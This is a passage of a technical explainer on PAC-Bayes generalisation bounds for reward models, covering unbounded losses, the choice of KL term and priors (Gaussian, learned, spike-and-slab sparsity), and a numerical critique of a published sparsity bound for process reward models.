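A good guess for λ makes this bound as tight as the small-kl form. In the example, the bound is 0.107 at λ = n, 0.131 at λ = 2n and 0.260 at λ = n/10. Its minimum, 0.106, is at λ ≈ 0.81n, which the developers could not have known in advance.

Starting from the small-kl theorem, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all λ at once, so there is no need to guess λ. This version adds only a logarithmic term like Maurer's and, when optimised over λ, is exactly as tight as the small-kl form. It is also easier to use in training, because the best posterior for any given λ has an explicit formula, proportional to P(h)·exp(−λL̂(h)). According to Alquier, it seems that no bound in the wider family containing both forms can improve on the small-kl form on average by more than the logarithmic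 term.

### Losses with no upper limit

The Bradley–Terry log loss is unbounded, so neither Hoeffding's lemma nor Maurer's inequality applies to it. Developers can make it bounded by changing the loss or the model's predictions, but the guarantee then covers the changed loss or predictions, not the original ones.

| Treatment | What the bound certifies |
|---|---|
| Use ranking error instead | The share of misordered pairs, regardless of how confident the model was |
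| Clip the loss at a value B | The average loss when every loss above B counts as B |
| Smooth the predicted probabilities | The log loss of the smoothed model |

Ranking error is the simplest choice. Developers can still train on the log loss and compute the bound on the ranking error afterwards, because the theorem allows any method of choosing Q. The 0.106 above is a bound of this kind.

Clipping the loss gives a valid upper bound on the average clipped loss, but this does not bound the average full log loss, which can be higher. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe how to correct for this by adding the expected excess above B as a separate term. The correction requires an assumption about how often very large losses occur.

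Clipping is safe in other problems. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, estimate a policy's return from data that another policy collected, and they clip the large weights this involves. Their loss is minus the return, and the returns are never negative, so clipping can only raise the loss. A bound on the clipped loss therefore also holds for the true loss.

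Smoothing mixes each predicted probability with one half. If p becomes 0.99p + 0.005, the log loss cannot exceed ln 200, about 5.3, and the model still prefers the same answer in every pair. Bounds for language models use similar smoothing. The guarantee covers the true log loss of the smoothed model but not that of the original, which may be infinite.

The penalty grows with the range of the loss. For a loss between 0 and B, developers divide the loss by B, apply the theorem and multiply the result by B. If the smoothed model has an average training loss of 0.15 and the KL term is still 2,000 nats, the square-root form gives a bound of 0.68, barely below the 0.69 loss of a model that always predicts 50%. The small-kl form gives 0.40. Since ranking error is at most the log loss divided by 0.69, the small-kl bound would guarantee a ranking error below 57%, whereas applying the theorem directly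 to ranking error gives a bound of 10.6%. Less smoothing distorts the predictions less but widens the range of the loss. Mixing in one part in a million instead of one in a hundred raises the maximum loss to 14.5.

Some losses have a limited range but rarely take extreme values. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses Wu and Seldin's "split-kl" bound, which applies to losses in any interval. The bound divides the loss at a chosen point and applies the small-kl form separately to the parts above and below. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that it is competitive with the small-kl form for losses with three possible values, such as a ranking loss that counts a tied pair as half an error.

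Other researchers leave the loss unbounded and make assumptions about its tail. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove one bound for losses whose exponential averages satisfy a condition like the one in Hoeffding's lemma. Another bound requires only a finite second moment (the average of the squared loss), so it also covers losses whose tails are too heavy for the first.

An upper bound on the population loss can fail only if the sampled losses are unusually low. As *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) notes, a proof therefore has to control deviations in only one direction. For non-negative losses, a finite second moment is enough. If M is an upper limit on the second moment of every model's loss, *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives

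L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(nλ) + λM/2,

again for a λ fixed in advance. With M = 1 and the best λ, the penalty in the example would be 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the smoothed log loss in the small-kl form.

It is hard to justify a value for M. It has to cover every model, not only the trained one, and a network that misorders some pairs can have an arbitrarily large log loss if its scores are large enough. M is therefore infinite unless the architecture limits the scores, in which case the loss is bounded after all. The second-moment bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues depends only on models drawn from Q, but it includes the average squared loss on new examples, which cannot be determined from the training data. If one pair in 100,000 had a loss of 500, such pairs would add 2.5 to the second moment, yet a training set of 100,000 pairs would contain none of them 37% of the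 time.

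## The KL term: choosing a prior and a posterior

Work on reward models uses two different KL divergences. The KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound compares two distributions over weights, the posterior Q and the prior P. The policy KL compares two distributions over answers to the same prompts, one from the policy being trained and one from a fixed reference model. Developers subtract a multiple of the policy KL from the reward during training to keep the policy close to the reference. Only the KL term applies to a reward model, because a reward model doesn't write answers.

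The KL term can be large even when the policy KL is small. Swapping two hidden units in a network, together with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves every output unchanged. The policy KL between the two versions is therefore zero, but a Gaussian posterior centred on the new weights is further from a prior centred on the old ones.

Tang and colleagues use both the KL term and the policy KL in one theorem about the error of a trained policy. The KL term measures how far the distribution over policies is from its prior. The policy KL is part of the objective, which is the reward minus β times the log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. They clip this log ratio between −τ and τ, so the value of one answer can vary by 1 + 2βτ. That range multiplies the penalty containing the KL term, which triples the penalty when β = 0.1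 and τ = 10.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a third KL divergence in their bound for *VRM*, a reward model that infers hidden variables for each example, such as the importance of safety for a prompt. Their bound on misordered pairs sums the divergence between the inferred variables and a fixed prior over all N training pairs, then divides by 2N − 1, so this term need not shrink with more data. The bound is never below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Under the prior, both answers have the same distribution of features, so the model misorders at least half of the pairs. Reducing the training error to q requires an average divergence of at least kl(q‖0.5) nats per pair, which by Pinsker's inequality makes the penalty at least 0.5 − q. With a training error of 5%, the bound is at least 0.547. The bound also includes no penalty for fitting the network's weights.

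### Gaussian priors and posteriors

Researchers often choose Gaussian distributions because the KL term then has a simple formula. They centre the prior on weights w₀ chosen in advance and the posterior on the trained weights w. If both distributions add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²),

where ‖w − w₀‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

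Suppose training moved the example reward model a distance of 10. The table gives the results for 100,000 pairs, assuming the noisy model still misorders 5% of them.

| σ | KL term (nats) | Square-root penalty | Small-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.16 | 0.149 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 1.58 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 50 million | 15.8 | 1.000 |

More noise lowers the penalty but makes the assumed 5% error less plausible. The empirical error in the bound is the average error of the noisy networks, and large noise may make those networks useless. A typical weight in a layer with 4,096 inputs is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so noise of 0.1 is six times as large as a typical weight. Across seven billion weights, noise of 0.1 moves the network about 8,400 units, more than 800 times as far as training did, and the network's scores would probably be close to random. Even noise of 0.01 is nearly two-thirds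 of a typical weight. There may be no value of σ that keeps both the error and the penalty low.

Dziugaite and Roy reduced this conflict by giving each weight its own noise level in the posterior. If weight i has posterior variance sᵢ and moved a distance mᵢ, it contributes

½(sᵢ/σ² − 1 − ln(sᵢ/σ²)) + mᵢ²/(2σ²)

to the KL term. A weight that hardly affects the output can keep the prior's noise and cost almost nothing. A weight that needs ten times less noise costs 1.8 nats plus the cost of its movement. Their networks had KL terms of 5,144 to 8,558 nats on the true labels and 201,131 nats on random labels. The noise also cost some accuracy: the noisy networks misclassified almost 3% of the training images, while the original networks misclassified at most 0.2%.

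Small per-weight contributions to the KL term add up in larger models. If the posterior's noise has a standard deviation just 1% smaller than the prior's for each of seven billion weights, the KL term is about 700,000 nats even if no weight has moved. A useful Gaussian posterior for a network of this size has to match the prior almost exactly in nearly every direction.

Developers can search for the posterior by running gradient descent on the bound itself, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. Researchers often multiply the KL term by a coefficient below 1 during this search. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) argue that the right coefficient can compensate for an imperfect training objective, and found that the best value may be above 1. Any coefficient is allowed during training,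 but the final bound has to include the full KL term.

### Choosing σ after training

The noise level σ is part of the prior, so developers cannot simply pick the value that gives the lowest bound. But they can list candidate priors in advance and divide δ among them, as with the grid of λ values. Dziugaite and Roy listed the prior variances 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and assigned 6δ/(π²j²) to the j-th. Neighbouring variances differ by about 1%, so the list always contains a value close to the best one below 0.1.

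Choosing the j-th variance adds ln(π²j²/6) nats to the KL term. In the example, σ = 0.1 corresponds to j = 230 and adds 11.4 nats, while σ = 0.01 corresponds to j = 691 and adds 13.6 nats. Both are negligible next to a KL term of 5,000. Developers could not use the same method to choose the centre w₀ freely, because a list covering seven billion coordinates would be so long that the penalty for choosing from it would cancel the benefit.

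### Why one trained network has an infinite KL term

Most developers deploy a single weight vector without noise, which corresponds to a posterior that puts all its probability on one point. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that the KL divergence is infinite unless the prior gives positive probability to every set of weight vectors that has positive probability under the posterior. A continuous prior gives any single point zero probability, so the KL term is infinite. In the Gaussian formula, −ln(sᵢ/σ²) likewise grows without limit as the posterior noise shrinks to zero.

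Song and colleagues overlook this in their bound for process reward models. They define the prior on a continuous space of weights, which their theorem allows. They put all the posterior mass on the trained weights φ̂ and replace the KL term with log(1/P(φ̂)). The replacement is correct if the prior is discrete and gives φ̂ a positive probability, but they later describe P(φ̂) as a "prior density".

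A density is a probability per unit of volume, so it can exceed 1 and depends on the units of measurement. For a Gaussian prior with σ = 0.01 on seven billion weights, the log of one over the density at the centre is about −26 billion, which would make the expression under the square root in their bound negative. Measuring the same weights in units of one thousandth would add 48 billion to the log and make the expression positive, without changing the model.

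Song and colleagues then approximate the KL term by counting the non-zero weights. This avoids the density, but gives a valid bound only if the prior also assigns positive probability to the exact values of those weights.

### Guarantees for a model that can be deployed

A discrete prior is always available because computers store weights with limited precision. But giving every setting of the weights equal probability amounts to counting models, which gives a vacuous bound for large networks. Rounding the weights helps only if the rounded model, or its difference from a model fixed in advance, has a short description under the prior. The guarantee then covers the rounded network, so developers need to measure the empirical error after rounding.

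The KL term is much smaller when developers choose among a few fixed checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). If the prior gives each of M checkpoints equal probability, the KL term for any single choice is ln M, as Tang and colleagues note in a corollary. They apply the rule to policies, but it works for reward models too. Suppose developers test checkpoints of the example model on 5,000 fresh pairs, and the best one misorders 5%. Replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) in the inequality for a fixed model gives the following bounds.

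| Checkpoints compared | ln M (nats) | Bound on the error of the chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 6.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 7.0% |

The developers must fix the checkpoints before seeing the 5,000 pairs. They cannot use the training pairs instead, because those pairs influenced every checkpoint. M must also count the candidates that the developers tested and rejected. If they use the results to train another checkpoint and test it on the same pairs, the ln M rule no longer applies.

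Disintegrated bounds, such as Alquier's bound for a single model, apply to one network drawn at random from a continuous posterior. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces them to work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007. In the version by Rivasplata and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training data and the draw of the network h,

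kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ≤ (ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

The first term on the right is the "disintegrated KL divergence". *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) points out that it depends only on the sampled network and the data. It depends on the ratio of two densities at the same point, so a change of units cancels out. For Gaussians with equal noise, its average is the ordinary KL term and its standard deviation is ‖w − w₀‖/σ. With σ = 0.1 in the example, it would usually be between 4,800 and 5,200 nats, so the bound would stay close to 0.149.

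In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) replace this random term with a Rényi divergence, which is twice the KL term for Gaussians with equal covariance. In the example, that would raise the bound to 0.207. But when they trained networks by minimising the bounds directly, the Rényi bound was the tightest in 20 of 24 comparisons. The random term in the older bounds could become very large and had made training unstable.

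Viallard and colleagues also report tighter bounds than ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy networks. In one experiment on handwritten digits, their bound was 0.019 and the ordinary bound was 0.045. Most of that difference comes from estimating the noisy network's average error with only 400 sampled networks, which requires a large allowance for sampling error. Dziugaite and Roy used 150,000 samples and needed an allowance of only 0.001 to 0.002. Sampling that many copies of a seven-billion-weight model would be impractical, so a bound that needs only one sampled network has an advantage.

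However, a disintegrated bound covers the sampled network, including its noise, so if σ is large enough to ruin the model, the guarantee applies to the ruined model. If the developers draw k networks and keep the best, they have to replace δ with δ/k.

Derandomised bounds remove the noise by showing that it makes little difference. The argument is simplest when developers freeze a language model and train only a linear layer that turns its internal features into a score. If the trained layer misorders a pair, adding symmetric noise to its weights leaves the pair misordered at least half the time. The trained layer's error is therefore at most twice the average error of the noisy versions. Viallard and colleagues credit Langford and Shawe-Taylor with using this symmetry for linear classifiers in 2002.

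For deeper networks, the usual method is to require a margin. A reward model would get credit for a pair only if the preferred answer led by at least γ. Noise that shifts each score by less than γ/2 then cannot reverse the order. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, combine an argument of this kind for classifiers with the fact that many hidden units stay inactive on a given input even after a small change to the weights. They obtain non-vacuous bounds for handwritten digits in some settings, using priors learned from data. According to Dziugaite and colleagues, most attempts to derandomise bounds for networks produced by ordinary training fail because the noise has to be tiny, which makes the KL term enormous.

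Developers could also deploy the noisy model itself, which an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound covers. For a bound on ranking error to apply, they would need to score both answers in a pair with the same draw of the weights. Scores from different draws could differ because of the noise alone, and the bound does not cover such comparisons.

### Priors centred on pretrained weights

A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model, so the pretrained weights are a natural centre for the prior. The KL term then depends only on how far fine-tuning moved the weights. In the example with σ = 0.1, moving them a distance of 10 gives a KL term of 5,000 nats. With a prior centred on zero, the KL term for the same model would be about 85 million nats if its weights had a typical size of 0.016. Zhu and colleagues use the same idea with a discrete prior. Their bound counts only the length of the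 weight update's description, because anyone with the pretrained checkpoint can add the update to recover the trained model.

*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) states that the prior must be independent of the sample used to compute the empirical error. A prior of this kind may therefore depend on any amount of other data. Pretraining satisfies the requirement if the preference data were collected separately and were not in the pretraining corpus.

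If the preference pairs and their labels were in the corpus, the proof fails at the step that exchanges the averages over samples and models, and the resulting bound can be far too low. Suppose the labels were assigned by coin toss and the pretrained model had memorised all 100,000 of them. Fine-tuning would have nothing to change, so the KL term and the empirical error would both be zero. The small-kl formula would then bound the error at 0.01%, while the true error on new pairs would be 50%.

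Contamination can also happen after pretraining. Many reward models start from instruction-tuned models, whose developers may have trained them on the same public preference datasets. If the prompts and answers had leaked without the labels, the proof would still work with those texts held fixed, but it would bound the error on fresh labels for the same pairs, not on new pairs. The simplest safeguard is to compute the bound on preferences collected after the starting model was finished.

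The independence requirement has one exception. Alquier describes a result by Dziugaite and Roy that allows the prior to depend on the sample, with a small correction to the bound, if a differentially private algorithm chose the prior. The output distribution of such an algorithm hardly changes when a single example changes. Ordinary pretraining is not differentially private, so the exception does not cover it.

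### Priors learned from part of the data

Developers can also train a first model on some of their preference data and centre the prior on its weights. They may train the final model on all the data, but only the pairs not used for the prior count in the empirical error and in n. Suppose the developers in the example use half of their pairs for the prior, and the final weights are a distance of 2 from its centre instead of 10. With σ = 0.1, the KL term falls from 5,000 to 200 nats. Even with only 50,000 pairs left, the small-kl bound falls from 0.149 to about 0.072, again assuming a noisy error of 5%.

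A prior sometimes has to depend on data for the bound to be non-vacuous. Dziugaite and colleagues studied the "oracle" prior, the average of the posteriors over all possible training sets. For bounds that are linear in the KL term, it gives the lowest expected bound of any prior chosen without the sample. They constructed a linear classification problem with 100 training examples in which even this prior gives a vacuous bound. The early examples had a large effect on the weights, and much of that effect was noise that no prior could predict without seeing those examples. When the prior could depend on the first 24 examples, the expected bound fell to about 0.15. On handwritten digits, approximations of such data-dependent priors gave a bound of 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound.

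*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports even smaller gaps between bounds and test errors. With learned priors, a network for handwritten digits had a bound of 1.5% and a test error of 1%. A noisy network with about 13 million weights had a bound of 18% and a test error of 14.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, this approach amounts to an ordinary train–test split with extra machinery. The posterior hardly moves from the prior and is no more accurate, so all the learning happens on the first part of the data and the second part only tests the result. The posterior also stayed close to the prior in Viallard and colleagues' experiments with their lower learning rate, where the divergence in the bound was at most 0.053 on handwritten digits. García-Pérez and colleagues'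 claim to have the first non-vacuous bounds for CIFAR-10 therefore makes sense only for priors that use no data, since the 18% bound came five years earlier.

The bounds remain valid despite this objection, but a tight bound with a learned prior may do little to explain why the final model generalises. A developer who only wants a guarantee will care whether the second stage of training improves the model enough to justify the KL term it adds.

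The ln M rule also applies to learned priors. Viallard and colleagues saved one prior after each of T passes over the first half of the data, then chose the one with the lowest error on the second half. The bound allows this choice, which they acknowledge may look like "cheating", because it holds for all T priors at once, with a penalty of ln T nats. For 100 priors, the penalty is 4.6 nats.

Recursive PAC-Bayes, a method by Wu and colleagues that Tasdighi and colleagues adapted for simulated robots, splits the data into several parts. The posterior from each stage becomes the prior for the next. The method writes the error of the new posterior Qₜ as

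L(Qₜ) = [L(Qₜ) − κL(Qₜ₋₁)] + κL(Qₜ₋₁),

where κ is a scaling factor below 1, and bounds the two parts separately. The difference in brackets, called the excess loss, tends to vary little if both models make mostly the same mistakes, and low variance permits a tight bound. The last term already has a bound from the previous stage, and multiplying it by κ stops the looseness of early stages from accumulating. Tasdighi and colleagues found that the guarantees became significantly tighter as they added stages.

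### Treating training as diffusion

Tang and colleagues also derive a KL term from the randomness of training itself. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, so the weights keep moving slightly even near an optimum. The theory approximates this movement as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which random noise pushes the weights around while the curvature of the loss pulls them back. In the long run, the weights have a Gaussian distribution around the optimum θ̂, and Tang and colleagues use this distribution as the posterior. For a prior with mean θ₀ and variance λ in every direction, their result becomes

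KL(Q‖P) ≤ ½[‖θ̂ − θ₀‖²/λ + (ε/(2mλ))·tr(Σ) − d + d ln λ − ln det(Σ) − d ln(ε/(2M))].

Here d is the number of weights, ε is the strength of the noise in the process, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise. The curvature in any direction lies between m and M. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances.

Nobody could evaluate this formula directly for a billion weights. Σ would have 10¹⁸ entries, and storing half of them (the matrix is symmetric) at two bytes each would take a million terabytes. Even with unlimited storage, a Σ estimated from the gradients of 100,000 examples would have a determinant of zero, because those gradients span at most 100,000 directions. The right side of the formula would then be infinite. Developers could assume that Σ is diagonal, but then they could just choose a separate noise level for each weight, as Dziugaite and Roy did, without any theory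 of diffusion.

The formula also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, but large networks usually have flat directions. For example, doubling one weight matrix and halving another that multiplies it can leave every output unchanged. The curvature in such a direction is zero unless a penalty on the size of the weights adds some. If it is zero, m is zero and the trace term is infinite.

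Even with positive curvature everywhere, the formula would be too loose, because it treats every direction as having the maximum curvature M. If the typical curvature is a tenth of M, this alone adds 1.15 nats per weight, or more than a billion nats in total. The formula is more practical for an update with 1,000 trainable numbers. Σ then has a million entries, and 100,000 gradients are enough to estimate it. The same looseness adds about 1,150 nats, which would add 0.076 to the square-root penalty.

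## Priors that favour sparse networks

A network is sparse if most of its weights are exactly zero. The positions and values of the nonzero weights are enough to reconstruct it, so a prior that favours zeros can make the KL term much smaller. For a network with billions of weights, though, a useful bound requires almost every weight to be zero, and ordinary pruning leaves far too many nonzero weights.

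The standard choice is a spike-and-slab prior. Each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − λ (the spike) and is otherwise drawn from a broad distribution such as a Gaussian (the slab). The probability λ is called the inclusion rate.

### The cost of naming the non-zero weights

Suppose training leaves k of a network's d weights non-zero. Bai, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, split the KL term for such a prior into a cost for the positions of the non-zero weights and a cost for their values. If the posterior uses one fixed set of positions, naming that set costs

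k·ln(1/λ) + (d − k)·ln(1/(1 − λ)) nats.

This is lowest at λ = k/d, where the first part becomes k·ln(d/k). The second part becomes (d − k)·ln(1 + k/(d − k)), which is at most k because ln(1 + x) never exceeds x. Naming the non-zero weights therefore costs at most

k·ln(d/k) + k nats.

Identifying 1,000 weights among seven billion takes 16.8 nats per weight, or about 24 bits. Each weight's value adds another 11.1 nats if the slab gives equal probability to each of the 65,536 values of a 16-bit number. The bound then covers a single network without noise. The table applies these figures to the example reward model, assuming that it still misorders 5% of its 100,000 training pairs.

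| Non-zero weights out of seven billion | Naming cost (nats) | Cost of values (nats) | Small-kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 1,100 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 | 16,800 | 11,100 | 0.362 |
| 10,000 | 144,600 | 110,900 | 0.945 |

To keep the bound below the chance error of 0.5, the model could have at most about 1,800 non-zero weights. Pruning rarely leaves so few. *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (Sun, Song and Liang, 2021) cites earlier work in which some networks performed acceptably with only 5% of their weights. But 5% of seven billion is 350 million weights, and specifying which ones they are would take about 1.4 billion nats.

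Developers have to fix λ before they see the data, when they don't yet know k. A poor guess makes little difference. If they set λ for 1,000 non-zero weights and end up with 2,000, specifying which weights are non-zero takes about 390 nats more than the roughly 32,000 needed with the best λ. They can also spread the prior over all possible values of k. In *A PAC-Bayes oracle inequality for sparse neural networks*, Steffen and Trabs (2022) give k non-zero weights a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ and treat all sets of k positions as equally likely. For 1,000 non-zero weights, this adds 693 nats to the number needed to specify their positions. Giving every k the same probability would add only ln d, or 23 nats, but would not favour sparser networks as strongly.

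Some published inclusion rates are much lower than k/d. The main theorem of Bai and colleagues uses a rate below 1/d, so naming each non-zero weight in a seven-billion-weight network would take more than 22.7 nats. They warn that the theory justifies this rate only as the amount of data grows without limit. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any rate fixed in advance, so developers who want a guarantee for one dataset can use k/d instead, which takes fewer nats per non-zero weight.

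The spike also has to be at exactly zero. Sun and colleagues replace the spike with a very narrow Gaussian, which makes training easier. But their prior gives each weight zero probability of being exactly zero, so a pruned network has an infinite KL term. A bound could cover a network with tiny random weights in place of the zeros, but not the pruned network itself.

### Why a Gaussian prior can penalise pruning

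Under a Gaussian prior centred on a network's starting weights, moving any weight away from its starting value increases the KL term, even if the new value is zero. Pruning a weight that started at w adds w²/(2σ²) to the KL term. For a typical weight of 1/64 (about 0.0156) and σ = 0.01, this is 1.2 nats. Pruning 90% of seven billion such weights would therefore add 7.7 billion nats.

Sakamoto and Sato (2022), in *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, encountered this problem with "winning tickets", small subnetworks that perform about as well as the full network when trained alone from their original starting weights. The usual way to find one is to train the network, remove the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and repeat. Under the Gaussian prior, the bound gets worse as the subnetwork gets sparser. The posterior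 also has to add noise to the removed weights, because zero variance there would make the KL term infinite.

They use a prior with a spike at zero and a slab centred on the starting weights. For a target of 90% sparsity, they set λ = 0.1. A removed weight then adds ln(1/0.9), or 0.1 nats, to the KL term, whatever its starting value. A kept weight adds ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, plus a contribution from its movement and noise. Removing one more weight therefore lowers the KL term by at least 2.2 nats. The noise affects only the weights that remain.

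The total can still be large. For a network of seven billion weights, specifying which weights remain at 90% sparsity would take 2.3 billion nats. That is less than the Gaussian prior's penalty at σ = 0.01, but far more than its penalty of 77 million nats at σ = 0.1, although that much noise would probably ruin the network.

Sakamoto and Sato also compared their spike-and-slab prior with a Gaussian centred on zero. They produced subnetworks of ResNet20, a small image classifier, with 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10 at different learning rates. When the learning rate was too high, the method failed to find winning tickets and many weights ended up near zero. The zero-centred Gaussian gave these subnetworks a much smaller KL term than the winning tickets, although the winning tickets had better test accuracy. With the spike-and-slab prior, the KL term and training error together separated the two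 groups.

These results help to explain which subnetworks generalise better, but they do not provide a useful guarantee. ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights, so specifying which 10% survive takes about 88,000 nats. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this alone adds 0.94 to the training error in the bound that Sakamoto and Sato used, which is more than the 0.9 error of guessing at random among ten classes.

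Sakamoto and Sato explain that the prior cannot be defined only on the weights that survive pruning, because the training data determined which weights survived and the prior must not depend on those data. Only the target sparsity can enter the prior. The KL term must therefore include the information needed to specify which weights are non-zero. In the example with 1,000 non-zero weights, leaving this out would remove 60% of the KL term, but the resulting bound would be unproven.

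Their experiments also support centring the slab on the starting weights. At a high learning rate, the method found winning tickets when it penalised distance from those weights, but not when it penalised the size of the weights. Flatter solutions, whose loss rises slowly as the weights move, also helped, and they tolerate more noise in the posterior. An optimiser designed to find flat solutions raised the test accuracy of VGG16, a larger classifier, from 67.1% to 70.4% on the 100-class version of the dataset at 90% sparsity.

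### A sparsity bound for process reward models

Song and colleagues apply the idea to process reward models. They argue that a sparsity prior lets them replace the KL term with a multiple of the number of non-zero weights, which they write as ‖φ̂‖₀. Their bound on the generalisation gap is

√[(c·‖φ̂‖₀·ln d + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

They don't define d, which is presumably the total number of weights, or give a value for the constant c. With c = 1, the formula allows ln d nats for each non-zero weight. If there are three or more such weights, that is enough to identify which they are, but not always enough to specify their values as well. To cover both for 700 non-zero 16-bit weights in a seven-billion-weight network, c would have to be about 1.24. The four papers they cite in support concern inactive hidden units, compressed networks and sparse attention, in which each token uses information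 from only some of the others.

Song and colleagues do not evaluate the bound, but it can be calculated using their figures. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the sparsest model they examined, has 7.11 billion weights, of which 2.9% are smaller than 10⁻⁴. If those count as zeros, 6.9 billion non-zero weights remain. With c = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 800,000, the approximate number of step labels in PRM800K, the bound on the gap is about 313, although the gap cannot exceed 1. If none of the weights counted as zero, the bound would be about 318. Reducing the bound to 1 for the same model would take about 78 billion independent examples.

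For a bound of 0.1 on the gap, the model could have only about 700 non-zero weights, or one in ten million. That is too few to represent a single token, which typically takes 4,096 numbers in a model of this size.

### Sparsity as a predictor

A quantity can predict which models generalise well even if the bound that contains it is vacuous. Song and colleagues use sparsity this way, as a substitute for a generalisation gap they cannot observe. They measured five process reward models on the PRM800K test set. The last column of the table gives the value of their formula with c = 1 and n = 800,000 for every model.

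| Model | Weights (billions) | Below 10⁻⁴, all weights | Below 10⁻⁴, last layer | Test cross-entropy | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 7.11 | 0.0290 | 0.0196 | 2.78 | 313 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 7.08 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 3.47 | 316 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 8.03 | 0.0068 | 0.0060 | 3.87 | 337 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B | 8.03 | 0.0068 | 0.0060 | 3.87 | 337 |
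| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 1.54 | 0.0029 | 0.0059 | 4.43 | 142 |

These figures are thin evidence for the "clear correlation" that Song and colleagues see in them. The two RLHFlow models have identical entries, although they led to different accuracies in another experiment, so one row may be a copying error. That leaves four distinct results. Total sparsity does not perfectly predict their order by test error, because the Qwen model is less sparse than the RLHFlow models but has a lower test error. A random order would match at least this well one time in six. Last-layer sparsity does predict the order correctly, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

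The bound ranks the models differently because it depends on the number of non-zero weights rather than their share. Skywork-PRM-1.5B has the smallest share of near-zero weights but by far the fewest weights, so it has the lowest bound, yet it also has the highest test error. Any explanation of the correlation based on the theory would have to account for this reversal.

Song and colleagues also report no training errors, so the generalisation gap can't be estimated from their test errors. The models learned from different data, so a high error on PRM800K might reflect a difference between datasets. The reported cross-entropies are strangely high, at four to six times the 0.69 per step that a model would score by always answering 50%. They may be sums over all the steps of a solution, as in the paper's training loss. Otherwise, the models are confidently wrong about many steps.

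A more basic problem is that the sparsity measure counts small weights as zeros. If a dense network's weights were normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.016, about 0.5% of them would be smaller than 10⁻⁴ in magnitude. Four of the five models have between 0.3% and 0.7%, which is what one would expect with no sparsity. The measure may mostly reflect the typical size of the weights. Rescaling the weight matrices can also change the count without changing the model's outputs.

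Song and colleagues' other evidence comes from a search method that uses process reward models to solve mathematics problems. A small controller network decides at each step how many partial solutions to sample and keep. When the controller was also given the reward model's sparsity, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the reward model. On AIME24, a harder competition, the gain was 0.3 to 1.1 points. Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, but they report no error bars, and a gain of 0.7 points on MATH-500 is between three and four problems.

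Even if the gains are real, they do not show that sparsity measures generalisation. Each reward model has a fixed sparsity value, and the controller trained with several of these models. It may have used the value only to identify the reward model, except for the two models that share a value. An arbitrary label for each model might have worked as well, but Song and colleagues did not test one. Accuracy also did not follow sparsity across the reward models. Skywork-PRM-1.5B, the least sparse model, gave the second-highest accuracy on both benchmarks, while Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B gave the lowest on AIME24 and nearly the lowest on MATH-500.

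A better way to test whether sparsity predicts generalisation would be to train many reward models on the same data, vary their sparsity and measure each model's generalisation gap. A guarantee can hold without any such correlation, as long as the zeros are exact, the prior is fixed in advance, the bound includes the full description length of the nonzero weights' positions and values, and the training error is that of the sparse model itself.

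### Sparse updates to a known model

Developers can place the spike at each pretrained weight instead of at zero, just as they can centre a Gaussian prior there. The number k then counts the weights that training changed. Each weight's contribution to the KL term is calculated as before, so 100 changed weights in the example would again give a bound of 0.122 if the updated model misordered 5% of the pairs. But a model with 100 changed weights keeps nearly everything it learned in pretraining, whereas a language model with only 100 non-zero weights could not process text. Placing the spike at the pretrained weights therefore makes it much easier to achieve a small KL term and a low training error together.

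Zhu and colleagues also count only the weight update in their bound, and they likewise argue that a tight bound requires reducing the update to as few parameters as possible.

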